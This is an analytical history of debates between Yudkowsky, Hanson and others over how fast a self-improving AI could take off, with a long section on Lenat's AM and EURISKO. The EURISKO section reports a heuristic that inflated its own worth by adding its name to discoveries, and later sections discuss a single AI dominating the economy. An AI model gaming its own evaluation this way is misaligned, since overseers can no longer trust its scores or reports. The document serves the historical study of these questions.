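Yudkowsky turned More's doubt into a stronger objection than More had made. He observed that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which could be a coincidence or a sign of a bottleneck that stops every kind of mind. A reasonable guess was that AIs would stop at "the same place as all the other sentients". The objection also fitted his own Algernon's Law, which holds that evolution would already have made any simple improvement to human intelligence that had no serious drawback. He admitted that, with these arguments behind it, More's view began to sound "almost inevitable".

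He replied that human intelligence doesn't build human brains. Genes produce a process that wires up the brain as it grows, and that process is far less intelligent than the person who results. If something stopped brains from improving, it was an obstacle for that process, and it tells us little about where an intelligent designer would stop.

This reply succeeds against the argument from clustering. Humans also resemble one another because they belong to one species and share nearly all their genes, so billions of people at a similar level are closer to a single observation. Yudkowsky's further claim, that giving an ability more neurons makes a person noticeably smarter, is much weaker. He said that he relied on evidence he had witnessed personally and could not formally prove without more experiments. To explain why brains had not simply grown larger, he argued that the extra neurons would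 use more energy than they were worth, since the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's supply.

More had another reason for doubt, which the reply doesn't address. Scientists who study the mind already have human-level intelligence, and they have not worked out how to build a higher level. An AI with the same ability would face the same problem. Unlike the scientists, who can't rewire their own brains, it could edit its own code, but that may not make its mind easy to improve. When Yudkowsky asked himself whether he could reach superintelligence if he could suddenly reprogram his neurons, he said he didn't know, and thought he would accidentally cripple himself first.

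### Hanson's argument from history

On 7 September, Yudkowsky posted extracts from his analysis to the Extropians list under the title *Human AI to superhuman*. Hanson replied the next day, asking where Yudkowsky's conclusions came from, if not from other cases in which intelligence had grown. People today know and can do vastly more than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago, and Hanson thought this long experience suggested slow growth. He argued that people try the easy, large improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter. He also argued that the whole world economy improves together, rather than one creature improving by itself, and that most growth comes from accumulating small improvements, as he had already told Clemmensen.

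Yudkowsky answered with an early version of his distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. "There aren't any self-enhancing intelligences in Nature," he wrote. He argued that a seed AI would optimise itself, unlike human brains, which evolution had optimised.

Hanson offered culture as a counterexample, as Baum would eight years later, because a society can choose what to teach its young. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had made people smarter, and that smarter people then produced more culture and larger populations, but being smarter had not made them smarter still. His reply is right about the design of the brain but less clearly right about intelligence, because Hanson had also mentioned that scores on tests of individual intelligence had risen dramatically. The rise took only a few generations, too fast for evolution to have caused it, so something in how people live and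 learn must have raised the scores.

Yudkowsky therefore gave a good reason not to predict a seed AI's speed from the speed of human history. But he didn't refute Hanson's point about easy improvements, which applies to anyone who tries the most promising improvements first, whether they are improving themselves or something else.

A week later, Hanson listed ten kinds of growth, including scientific progress, the growth of cities, animal learning and advances in computer hardware, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept as relevant. Yudkowsky accepted none. He called reasoning by analogy "worthless", even when it favoured his own side, and said that he could rely on his design instead. Hanson had already noticed that Yudkowsky did use analogies, mostly with the history of AI research. Without those analogies, all of Yudkowsky's evidence came from an untested design. He acknowledged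 this, describing his theory as advanced enough "to disprove, but not to prove".

### One mind and a whole society

Yudkowsky answered the point that growth is social by arguing that a society progresses steadily because its members differ. A genius has only so many insights and then passes their prime, so each breakthrough eventually stalls, but another genius eventually arrives and overcomes the obstacle. He asked Hanson to imagine that all the world's physicists had exactly the same ability. They would not discover Newton's theory of gravitation until all of them were Newtons, or reach twentieth-century physics until all of them were Einsteins. He thought an AI would be more like these physicists than like a real society, though he acknowledged that this was "not necessarily true".

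The comparison supports his claim that an AI's progress would be uneven, but it also gives a reason to expect long delays. A society of only Newtons would have no Einstein to help when it got stuck, and an isolated AI would have the same problem. The comparison also doesn't explain how one AI could replace the specialists whose work everyone else depends on, which was Sandberg's objection to Clemmensen too. These two problems make Hanson's argument the stronger one.

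### Large insights and small ones

Yudkowsky thought that AI research itself had advanced through a few "big wins" separated by long periods of failure. His examples included EURISKO, neural networks and the speech-understanding program HEARSAY II. Hanson argued that if half a dozen large insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Since this is plainly false, he concluded, most of the skill must come from many small insights that take years to accumulate.

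Yudkowsky wrote the page, giving about a sentence to each of five insights. The insight for neural networks was to capture a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He added that the central insight of general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand, because it is one large insight into a very complex structure. But he described that structure as consisting of many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones, so he conceded much of Hanson's argument. A physicist has to learn the small insights before the large one is useful, and a seed AI would have to acquire them from somewhere.

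The two men disagreed partly about whether the large insights were running out. Hanson thought researchers had found most of them early and were now finding fewer, although some had to wait for computers fast enough to test them. Neural networks, which became the basis of most later AI, are evidence for both men's views. They show that at least one very large gain was still to come in 1998, but it required much faster hardware and many smaller advances.

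### Faster growth and sudden leaps

When Yudkowsky did appeal to history, he pointed to sudden changes. He called the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, "a very sharp event", and said that writing and printing had each made progress much faster. Hanson answered that these changes had raised the rate of growth but not caused a sudden leap in the level reached. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold within a few years.

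Hanson accepted that growth could become much faster, but he rejected "AI gods in a few weeks". Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, had described two modes of economic growth. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience limits how much they invest. In the fast mode, the only limit on investment is the world's wealth. He thought historical trends pointed to a change to the fast mode in about a century and a half.

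Yudkowsky said he didn't see what population had to do with his claim, which was about intelligence. He was right that the two are different. There is also no strict boundary between a higher growth rate and a leap, since anything that doubles every month will be about four thousand times larger after a year. But Hanson's point does mean that the historical changes Yudkowsky cited aren't precedents for such a fast takeoff. None of them produced growth nearly that fast, so they don't make a takeoff lasting weeks any more likely.

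### Do improvements get harder faster than the AI gets better?

Late in September, Hanson restated his point about easy improvements in a form that Yudkowsky welcomed as "the kind of argument I wanted to hear". He imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which either fails or makes the AI 10 per cent better. As the AI improves, it can test and carry out each idea more quickly. But it tries the most promising ideas first, so it has to test more and more of them to find one that works. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the difficulty of its problems.

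The outcome depends on whether the AI's speed or the difficulty of the next improvement grows faster, and a fairly small change in how quickly the problems get harder makes the difference between an explosion and a slow decline. Suppose each success makes the AI work 10 per cent faster. If each improvement takes 5 per cent more work than the last, the AI will find it in about 95 per cent of the time the last one took, and an endless series of improvements would take only 22 times as long as the first. If each improvement takes 20 per cent more work, it takes about 9 per cent longer than the last, and the fiftieth takes about seventy times as long as the first.

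Yudkowsky accepted that an AI working through one list would slow down as Hanson described. But an AI that became more intelligent could write a new list, with ideas the old version could not have had. If it couldn't write a new list, it had bottlenecked. He compared the AI to a climber whose arms grow longer with each rung of a ladder. The arms grow quickly at first and then more slowly, so a climber who can't reach the next rung after a few tries will probably never reach it alone and has to wait for a person to help.

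The new list is a real difference between a seed AI and a self-optimising compiler. But Hanson pointed out that changes to the architecture also vary in difficulty, and that programmers naturally try the best ones first. He granted that an improving AI could add to its list, but said the same was true of most of the growth processes he had named. Scientists, for example, think of new experiments because of what they have already discovered. Yet those processes had rarely grown faster than exponentially, and Hanson asked for an argument that an AI would be different.

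Yudkowsky had shown that an AI's ideas need not run out. To reach superintelligence, the AI would also need each new list to contain improvements that were large enough and easy enough for it to find, and he gave no good reason to expect that. Hanson's examples make this less likely but don't rule it out, because none of them involved a mind that could rewrite its own design. In 2013, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI improves further when it uses its gains in intelligence to improve itself again. Neither he nor Hanson could measure those returns in 1998.

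## Who does the hard part: EURISKO and the hand-built seed

Yudkowsky's series of gains starts from a seed AI that already works, which in the 1990s meant one whose abilities programmers had written by hand. This invites the criticism that self-improvement may be the easy part, if people have to do the hard parts before it can begin.

Two readings of that criticism lead to opposite forecasts. On the sceptical reading, the machine only improves what people have made. A program that makes its own routines 30 per cent faster can tune a design, but that is little evidence that it could have produced one. On the fast reading, people have already solved the hardest problems, so a machine that can run continuously might solve the rest quickly.

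Some invented figures show how the readings differ. Suppose designing an AI took 1,000 researcher-years and tuning it took another 10, and the finished AI can do all the tuning. If the next big advance needs a new design, that means another 1,010 researcher-years of work, and the AI can do only 10 of them, or just under 1 per cent. If the old design is good enough and only needs more tuning, the AI can do nearly all the remaining work. The AI is equally skilled in both cases, so the forecast depends on whether the next step needs a new architecture. Even a partial redesign favours the sceptic. If people have to redo only a twentieth of the design, that takes them 50 researcher-years, and the AI saves them about 17 per cent of the total work.

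Yampolskiy (2015) reports an extreme version of the sceptical view, in which self-improvement is a "Catch 22" because starting it takes more than human ability. That goes too far, since people already improve AI systems. But they do it as a large community, and a machine equal to one researcher might make no progress alone. Yudkowsky leaned towards a fast takeoff in 1998, when he guessed that a seed AI would "go all the way" once it understood its own architecture.

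The best early evidence comes from AM and EURISKO, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. He kept unusually frank records of which parts of the work he did and which the programs did.

### What AM discovered

AM did elementary mathematics. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) describes how it started with a hundred sketchy concepts from set theory, such as the union of two sets, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding new ones. It kept a list of small tasks, each with reasons for doing it, and worked on whichever had the highest priority. In an hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the fact that every whole number splits into primes in only one way.

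*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) traces several of these discoveries, using a partial MIT reconstruction of Lenat's programs. When some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, one heuristic made the overlap into a new concept. AM found that some factorisations of numbers were pairs, made a concept of those and looked at which numbers had them, which led it to the primes. Another heuristic restricted an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. AM restricted addition to primes, compared the sums with the even numbers and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

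It is less clear that AM discovered numbers. AM had one test for whether two lists were equal and another for whether they were the same size. A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size became equal, and did it by replacing every item with the letter T. A list of three Ts could then stand for the number three. But it was Lenat who recognised these lists as numbers and named them. Haase objected that AM had produced only tokens, and that the human reader supplied the idea they stood for. Lenat himself discounted the discovery of arithmetic because AM had started with bags, collections in which repeated items count, and bags are already the natural way to represent what arithmetic works on.

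### Why AM stalled

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explained that AM had really been exploring short programs in Lisp, the language he wrote it in, rather than mathematics. Each concept had a few lines of code that tested whether something was an example of it. The code for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that all its members were sets. When AM changed "set" to "list" in this code, it got another sensible concept, a list of lists.

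Such crude edits usually break a program. They worked for AM because Lisp can state common mathematical functions briefly, so a small change to one useful definition often produced another. Lenat credited the people behind the language, including John McCarthy and Alonzo Church, and wrote that AM's success now looked "like a fluke". As AM built new concepts from old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the edits stopped producing much of value.

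Lenat also thought AM needed new heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown wrote that AM was ultimately limited by its failure to find powerful new ones for the fields it opened up. AM had invented number theory, but it kept exploring the field with the heuristics Lenat had written for sets.

Haase's explanation was that some of AM's heuristics produced things that AM couldn't build on. A hundred concepts combined two at a time give at most 10,000 new ones, and a program that can't combine those in turn will eventually stop. CANONIZE recognised only a few fixed kinds of change to a list, and it worked only once because a row of identical Ts left no further changes for it to recognise. Haase was writing a program called Cyrano that would always be able to build on its discoveries, but in 1987 he could still only predict what it would find.

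Other researchers doubted that anyone could learn much from AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as their example of a large, impressive program whose theoretical content was unclear, and called its techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat accepted their general point about standards in AI research, but thought most of their detailed questions had answers. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said AM's behaviour was a success but its methodology was a failure, because nobody had followed it up to learn why it worked and where it failed. This was too harsh, since Haase had rebuilt part of AM and considered Lenat's own follow-up a novelty in a field that usually dropped projects after a few examples. Ritchie and Hanna's criticism is harder to answer, because a discovery program deserves less credit if nobody can tell how much of the discovery its author put in.

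By Lenat's own account, people had done much of the hard part of AM's work before it ran, by creating the language it used.

### How EURISKO rewrote its own rules

Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 to discover heuristics as well as concepts. At first he let the heuristics that had worked well in AM work on one another, and the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an If part and a Then part, some more than a page of code, and AM's crude edits almost always ruined them.

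The solution was to break the rules into small pieces. EURISKO stored each concept as a "unit", which was like a form with labelled slots. The unit for an energy gun in a war game had slots for the categories it belonged to, the damage it did and its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics were units too, with their code spread over dozens of slots. One slot held a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant, another a slower test of whether it really was, and others conjectures to make or messages to print. Over six years the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. A small change to three lines with a known purpose often produced another sensible rule, just as small changes to AM's definitions had often produced other sensible definitions.

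Because heuristics and concepts had the same form, a heuristic could work on either. Lenat describes a rule called H12 that had succeeded many times. Another rule was to generalise anything with such a record, so EURISKO changed an "and" to an "or" in H12's quick test. The new test marked H12 as relevant much more often, but it was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing "and" with "or" in the If slot of a heuristic. At first it used these rules only some of the time and recorded how they did. It eventually kept the rule about "and" and "or", along with a variant of another.

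EURISKO had changed the way it looked for changes, so this was a small case of recursive self-improvement.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the national championship in California in July 1981, for which players designed fleets on a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. Designing a single ship involved some fifty decisions about armour, fuel, weapons and so on.

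Nobody connected with EURISKO had ever played the game. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to cover it and supplied a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO altered the design, fought simulated battles between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In the first exchange of fire, a typical opponent destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and lost 5 of its own 20. After five exchanges, the opponent had no ships left.

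EURISKO won the tournament. The organisers then changed the rules to remove most of what it had exploited, and it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Some of what it had learned carried over, including a rule that the best design is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme.

Lenat admitted that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game but little that would apply to a real navy. Under the rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave each one 101, so the first such hit left 100 people, still enough to run the ship.

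After about every twelve hours of computing, Lenat looked through the results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone. He didn't say how he arrived at the split, and it seems to cover only the work on the fleet, not the years he had spent developing the program until it could contribute.

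Results elsewhere were mixed. In circuit design, the project's expert, James Gibbons of Stanford, decided that EURISKO was working at too low a level of detail. After the team gave it a new starting vocabulary, it found a compact component that computed two logical functions at once. In mathematics, it considered a thousand concepts over about 500 hours and found 200 of them interesting. It produced 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful new ones specific to set theory or number theory.

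### EURISKO's attempts on its own code

EURISKO could also edit parts of its own program, because Lenat had entered descriptions of about half its functions. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two things are the same object, and a more general test, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO found that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL, and tried putting EQ in front of EQUAL. To Lenat's surprise, this made EQUAL faster, because that version of Lisp had a flaw. EURISKO then swapped the two tests for each other throughout its code. A few of the swaps were improvements, but most were useless or introduced bugs.

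EURISKO did worse with the procedure that decided what to work on next. Lenat had stored this procedure as ordinary units so that the program could improve it, but every change it made caused bugs. He blamed the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

One new heuristic reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. He found that whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Any safeguard in code that EURISKO could edit could be manipulated in the same way, so he put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't change it. Another heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were bad, and it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.

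This record mostly supports the sceptical reading. The hard step was finding a way to write rules so that small changes to them made sense, and people did most of that work. For instance, Lenat and his colleagues noticed that many rules ended by printing something, so they gave printing its own slot, then did the same for one kind of action after another. Lenat also worked with W. W. Bledsoe and Herbert Simon to condense most of AM's 243 heuristics into 50 for EURISKO.

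But EURISKO also did some of this work. When the slot that listed a circuit's parts became overcrowded, EURISKO replaced it with separate slots for gates, wires and other components. In mathematics, it invented seven useful kinds of slot. Lenat thought that creating new slots might be one of the most important things EURISKO could do in the long run, although it rarely did so. In terms of the invented figures, EURISKO did much of the tuning and a few of the 1,000 researcher-years of design.

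### Cyc or a better architecture

When Yudkowsky cited EURISKO as a big win in September 1998, Hanson replied that he was ignoring the "big lesson" Lenat himself had drawn, which was that progress now depended on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge. Lenat had acted on this by starting Cyc, a project in which people enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. Hanson still admired Cyc in 2008, when he wrote an essay titled "I Heart Cyc" as part of a debate with Yudkowsky that was later published as a book.

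Lenat didn't yet draw this lesson in his 1983 paper, where he proposed to look for better slots and concentrate on circuit design. But the paper contains evidence for the lesson. EURISKO included a few completely general methods, such as generating possibilities and testing each one, which had hardly ever produced a useful result. Lenat found it more efficient to write a specific heuristic for each new situation.

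Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked the understanding of architecture it needed to take on new subjects. AM and EURISKO each produced a burst of ideas and then levelled off, as Yudkowsky expected any mind of fixed intelligence to do. Adding facts would give such a program more material without improving its ability to work with it.

EURISKO's failures fit both accounts. It ruined its own control procedure because it didn't understand programs, which is Yudkowsky's point. It could do nothing in Traveller until someone had typed in 146 concepts, and it couldn't have learned the price of a missile from any insight into its own design, which is Hanson's. The accounts also differ on who does the hard part. If a machine lacks one deep insight, it might race ahead once it has it, but if it lacks millions of facts, someone has to gather them, and a program can't find them by studying its own code.

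A few years later, Yudkowsky moved closer to the sceptical reading, at least for the early stages. He wrote that a young AI would understand only small parts of itself and would need programmers to tell it what counted as an improvement. Even after the AI had taken over much of the routine work, overall progress might still depend almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. He described recursive self-improvement as a consequence of building a seed AI, not an easy way to get one.

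### If AI is hard, does it arrive on faster computers?

The sceptical reading implies that people will need a long time to build a machine that can improve itself. Billy Brown, another member of the Extropians list, argued that a long delay, which may sound reassuring, would make the takeoff faster. In *Intelligence, IE, and SI*, Brown (1999) imagined the same human-level AI program arriving at three different dates.

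| Arrival | Speed of hardware compared with a human brain | Time for the AI to improve itself |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2020 | about equal | years or decades |
| A decade or two later | 1,000 times | days |
| 2050 to 2060 | 1,000,000 times | minutes |

The arithmetic is right. Ten years of work takes less than four days at a thousand times the speed, and about five minutes at a million times. Brown conceded that an AI in the first case might run out of ideas and have to wait for better hardware. He thought an AI on faster hardware would reach any such limit sooner and at a higher level, and he found it hard to imagine an AI in the third case reaching a limit at all. Yudkowsky had also expected a seed AI to have spare computing power, but he thought the reason would be its wasteful code. Brown argued that the spare power builds up while people are still struggling to write the program.

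The argument depends on why AI is hard. If it is hard because people lack an idea, and computers improve while people look for it, the finished program will have far more computing power than it needs, as Brown says. If AI is hard because it takes an enormous amount of computation, the first program that works will use all the hardware there is. Brown rules this out by assuming the same program in all three cases. He also assumes that the AI's own improvements are no harder to find in the third case than in the first. A problem that took human researchers an extra forty years to solve would probably be difficult for a machine of similar ability too. If each improvement took a thousand times as much thought, hardware a thousand times as fast would find improvements no faster than in the first case.

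Brown had answered this in an exchange a few days earlier. Yudkowsky had said that most major bottlenecks can be overcome with a very slight increase in intelligence, and that he assumed the same would hold for AIs, for lack of a better-supported alternative. Brown added that when progress on a problem slows to a stop, only one approach has run out, and that sooner or later someone sees the problem in completely different terms and easy gains become available again. He thought Hanson's argument about easy improvements missed this, because such breakthroughs come from insight, not more effort.

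Lenat's switch to small slots was such a breakthrough, and it made heuristics easy to improve again. But it took people about six years, and the program that needed the switch could not have made it itself. EURISKO is evidence that a change of approach can restart progress, but also that changing its approach may be the last thing a self-improving program learns to do.

### Leitl's case against writing AI by hand

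By September 1999 Brown was less sure of a fast takeoff. He thought an AI written with fairly comprehensible techniques could understand its own workings and improve very quickly, but one made of opaque structures that no mind of human intelligence could decipher would improve slowly. He considered the opaque kind somewhat more likely. This is compatible with his argument in February that the harder AI is to build, the faster it will take off. That argument was about missing ideas, which stop being a problem once someone has them, whereas opacity would still hinder the AI's attempts to improve itself once it was running.

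Eugene Leitl, also on the list, quoted this message and rejected the assumption that anyone had to understand an AI to build or improve it. He wrote that "human-coded AI will never become relevant". He thought people might provide the conditions for intelligence to emerge, but could never write all of it. Evolution had produced minds without understanding anything, so he proposed starting with a simple program that was easy to modify and letting huge numbers of variants compete on fast hardware. He thought the starting point would hardly matter once this was under way, and that the result would be dangerous to build because its improvements would lead to further improvements.

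If Leitl was right, the criticism of hand-built seeds doesn't apply, because nobody does the hard part by hand. Yudkowsky had already argued against evolving a whole AI. He was willing to use evolution for small components, because small programs can be bred in large populations. But he thought it implausible that anyone would have enough computing power to run a thousand competing seed AIs before they had enough to build one that improved itself.

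EURISKO gives a further reason for doubt. In one experiment it simulated the evolution of animals, which made almost no progress when mutations were random and rapid progress when heuristics guided them. Lenat saw the same problem in software, where a random change to a large program nearly always produces an error. The starting program therefore matters a great deal. Leitl did ask for one that was easy to evolve, but finding a form in which small changes are usually meaningful was what had taken Lenat so long.

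### What deep learning changed

Leitl was right that people wouldn't write the abilities of advanced AI by hand, but today's leading systems get theirs from deep learning rather than evolution. Deep learning trains large neural networks on data. A language model's abilities depend on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. People write a program that has the model predict the next word of a text, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of words, the model can translate, summarise and write software, though nobody has written rules for these tasks. Further training rewards the model for solving problems.

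The training program solved Leitl's problem of finding useful changes. It calculates a helpful direction for every weight at once, instead of relying on random mutations, which provide no information about which way to go.

It also partly settles the argument over Cyc. Lenat and Hanson were right that an intelligent program needs an enormous number of small pieces of knowledge. But nobody has to type them in one at a time, because language models get them from text that people wrote for other reasons. Given enough text and computing power, a fairly simple procedure could do the work that looked hardest in 1998.

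A seed AI was supposed to rewrite its own source code, but the code that runs a language model is short and contains almost none of its knowledge. The knowledge is in the weights, which are much like the opaque structures Brown had in mind, since neither people nor the model can read them as a programmer reads a program. An AI trying to build better successors can instead work on the training method, which includes the network's design, the data, the rewards and the procedure that adjusts the weights. People write or choose all of these, and an AI can work on them without understanding the weights. This greatly weakens Brown's reason for expecting an opaque AI to improve slowly.

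Language models are also much better than EURISKO at changing code. EURISKO needed code in three-line pieces with known purposes because it had no other way to determine what a change would mean. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human-written code, so they can suggest sensible changes to code that nobody has prepared for them. AlphaEvolve relies on this ability when it rewrites parts of Google's software, as do agents that rewrite the programs around their own models.

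Testing the changes has become harder, however. A simulated Traveller battle took between 2 and 30 minutes, so EURISKO's 1,300 hours of computing on the game were enough for at least 2,600 battles. If testing a new training method takes a week, the same 1,300 hours are enough for seven trials. Researchers save time by trying ideas on small models first, but an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

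The question of who does the hard part now applies to the training method. If the next step needs a fundamentally different method, someone has to invent it, and an AI that only tunes the existing one will save little of that work, as in the sceptical reading. The fast reading has changed more. When people expected to write AI by hand, a sufficient design left only programming, which a machine could do at its own speed. If today's training method is sufficient, much of the remaining work is running it with more computing power and data. An AI can generate some of the data and make the computation more efficient, but it can't obtain more chips by rewriting its code.

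## Later disputes over how fast a takeoff would be

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, about whether a single self-improving AI could race ahead of all others. Hanson thought it would not, because it would have to get most of what it needs, such as chips it can't make itself, from the rest of the economy, and improvements would therefore spread among many firms and machines. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the essays. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's abilities.

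Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter more than almost any earlier development. They disagreed mainly about whether a single hand-coded AI could go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson gave this less than a 1 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky more than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky noted that most critics of the scenario objected to its speed, but Hanson objected to the idea that it would happen in one place.

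### A firm whose tools improve its tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. Tools often help to improve other tools, which may then help to improve the first ones. Hanson observed that a set of tools sometimes improves very quickly this way, but that such bursts usually run out. He counted only three in human history that had greatly and lastingly raised the world's growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

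Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that claims to have found the next set of tools that can rapidly improve one another. It plans to spend millions on the tools its own toolmakers use, and to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. If nothing would, he saw no reason to believe the same story about a small team of AIs, or a single one.

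Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that computers could make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. His team built a working system, and in 1968 he showed it to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included hypertext, video conferencing, email and the first computer mouse the public had seen. Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought he had come closer than anyone to carrying out UberTool's plan. Engelbart understood years before most people what computers could do, and his skilled team used its own tools to improve those tools. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

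Hanson argued that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had helped with the wrong part of the work. He agreed that Engelbart was right to be enthusiastic about cutting and pasting text, but suggested that he could have overestimated how much of the effort of writing went into struggling with the typewriter. If Engelbart was wrong by a factor of ten, he might expect a 20 per cent gain in productivity and get only 2 per cent. Yudkowsky's reason was that the hard part is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and the tools could not improve the brain that does it. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that a modern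 office worker was only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that the only gains that matter are those used to make still better tools, and that office work contributes little to that.

He also pointed out that a small team produces very little of the progress it depends on. If a team creates 1 per cent of the advances it uses and becomes 50 per cent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5 per cent. To speed up that progress by 50 per cent, the team would have to become 51 times as productive.

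This second explanation is close to Hanson's, since a team that gets 99 per cent of its progress from outside depends on a large community. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would be different because it could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work. His argument is a good reason not to treat Engelbart's failure as proof that an AI would fail too, but it assumes that the AI can replace a great many specialists, which Hanson doubted.

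### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky expected an AI's progress to be uneven for several reasons. He defined three of them in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) and added recursion soon afterwards.

In a cascade, one development makes a different one possible. Farming led to regular trade, for example, which led to records of debts and then to writing. In a cycle, the same step repeats, with each round's output becoming the next round's input, as when an investor reinvests interest. An insight, such as Newton's calculus, is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier. In recursion, a mind redesigns its own methods of thinking. Suppose someone asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI's own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one and start its next task with a better memory.

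Yudkowsky illustrated cycles with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes, so it resembles the feedback ratio *g*. The team drew out a control rod in stages, and the radiation rose and levelled off each time until *k* reached 1.0006, when the radiation kept rising. At that value, the number of neutrons doubles after about 1,155 rounds of splitting, whereas at 0.9994 it would halve over the same number of rounds.

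The reactor shows how a tiny change can turn a process that dies out into one that runs away. But a commenter on the essay observed that Fermi had a precise theory and had calculated that the reaction would sustain itself once the pile had 57 layers. Nobody had a comparable theory of self-improvement. Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI's growth would be less regular than a reactor's, because an AI has to invent a new improvement each time.

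Recursion was the most important of the four to Yudkowsky's argument, because he thought history contained almost none of it. He had argued, when distinguishing weak from strong self-improvement, that science and industry came from brains that stayed the same. The way evolution works has also changed only a few times, such as when sexual reproduction appeared. Yudkowsky called the part that stays the same a "protected" level. He accepted that writing and science had improved how people think, but considered their effect on the brain itself shallow. In an AI that could rewrite all of its own code, no part of the thinking would be protected.

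Hanson tested this as a theory of history. If changes to the thinking process matter most, they should coincide with the largest increases in growth. Yet the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have increased growth by similar amounts, and only the first involved a new kind of brain. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to help farmers. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the theory, and that he hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation. He thought farming mattered mainly because it led to things like cities, specialists and writing.

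Hanson's test counts against the claim that changes to the thinking process have mattered most so far. It is weaker evidence about an AI that rewrites its own design, because none of his three cases involved such rewriting. His more damaging point was that the ability to change one's own design does not necessarily bring "the wisdom to usefully make such changes". EURISKO improved some of its own heuristics, but its changes to the procedure that chose its next task only caused bugs.

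### One AI against the whole economy

Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far the winner of a competition gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and smaller if information leaks, rivals share standards or they need one another's products. The first form of life seems to have eliminated all its competitors, whereas farming and industry spread more evenly. Hanson attributed this more even spread mainly to leakier information. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how quickly a competitor can turn its output into a resource for itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

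Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky expected little sharing, because two AIs with different designs would store even the concept of an apple in incompatible forms, and each would usually find it easier to learn about apples for itself. Hanson answered that new technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then converge on standards, after which a loner who starts from scratch rarely beats groups that share their improvements.

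Hanson's prediction has held up better. Most leading language models now use the same basic architecture, the transformer, and learn from much of the same text. As Yudkowsky expected, engineers still can't copy one model's knowledge of apples from its weights into a differently built model. But one model can write text for another to learn from, which achieves much the same thing.

In 2010 Hanson returned to his 1998 point about large and small insights by comparing minds to cities. He imagined a genius who discovers a deep theory of cities, designs a city far better than New York, and uses the profits to build a war machine. He wrote that nobody worries about this because cities work well when people get many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

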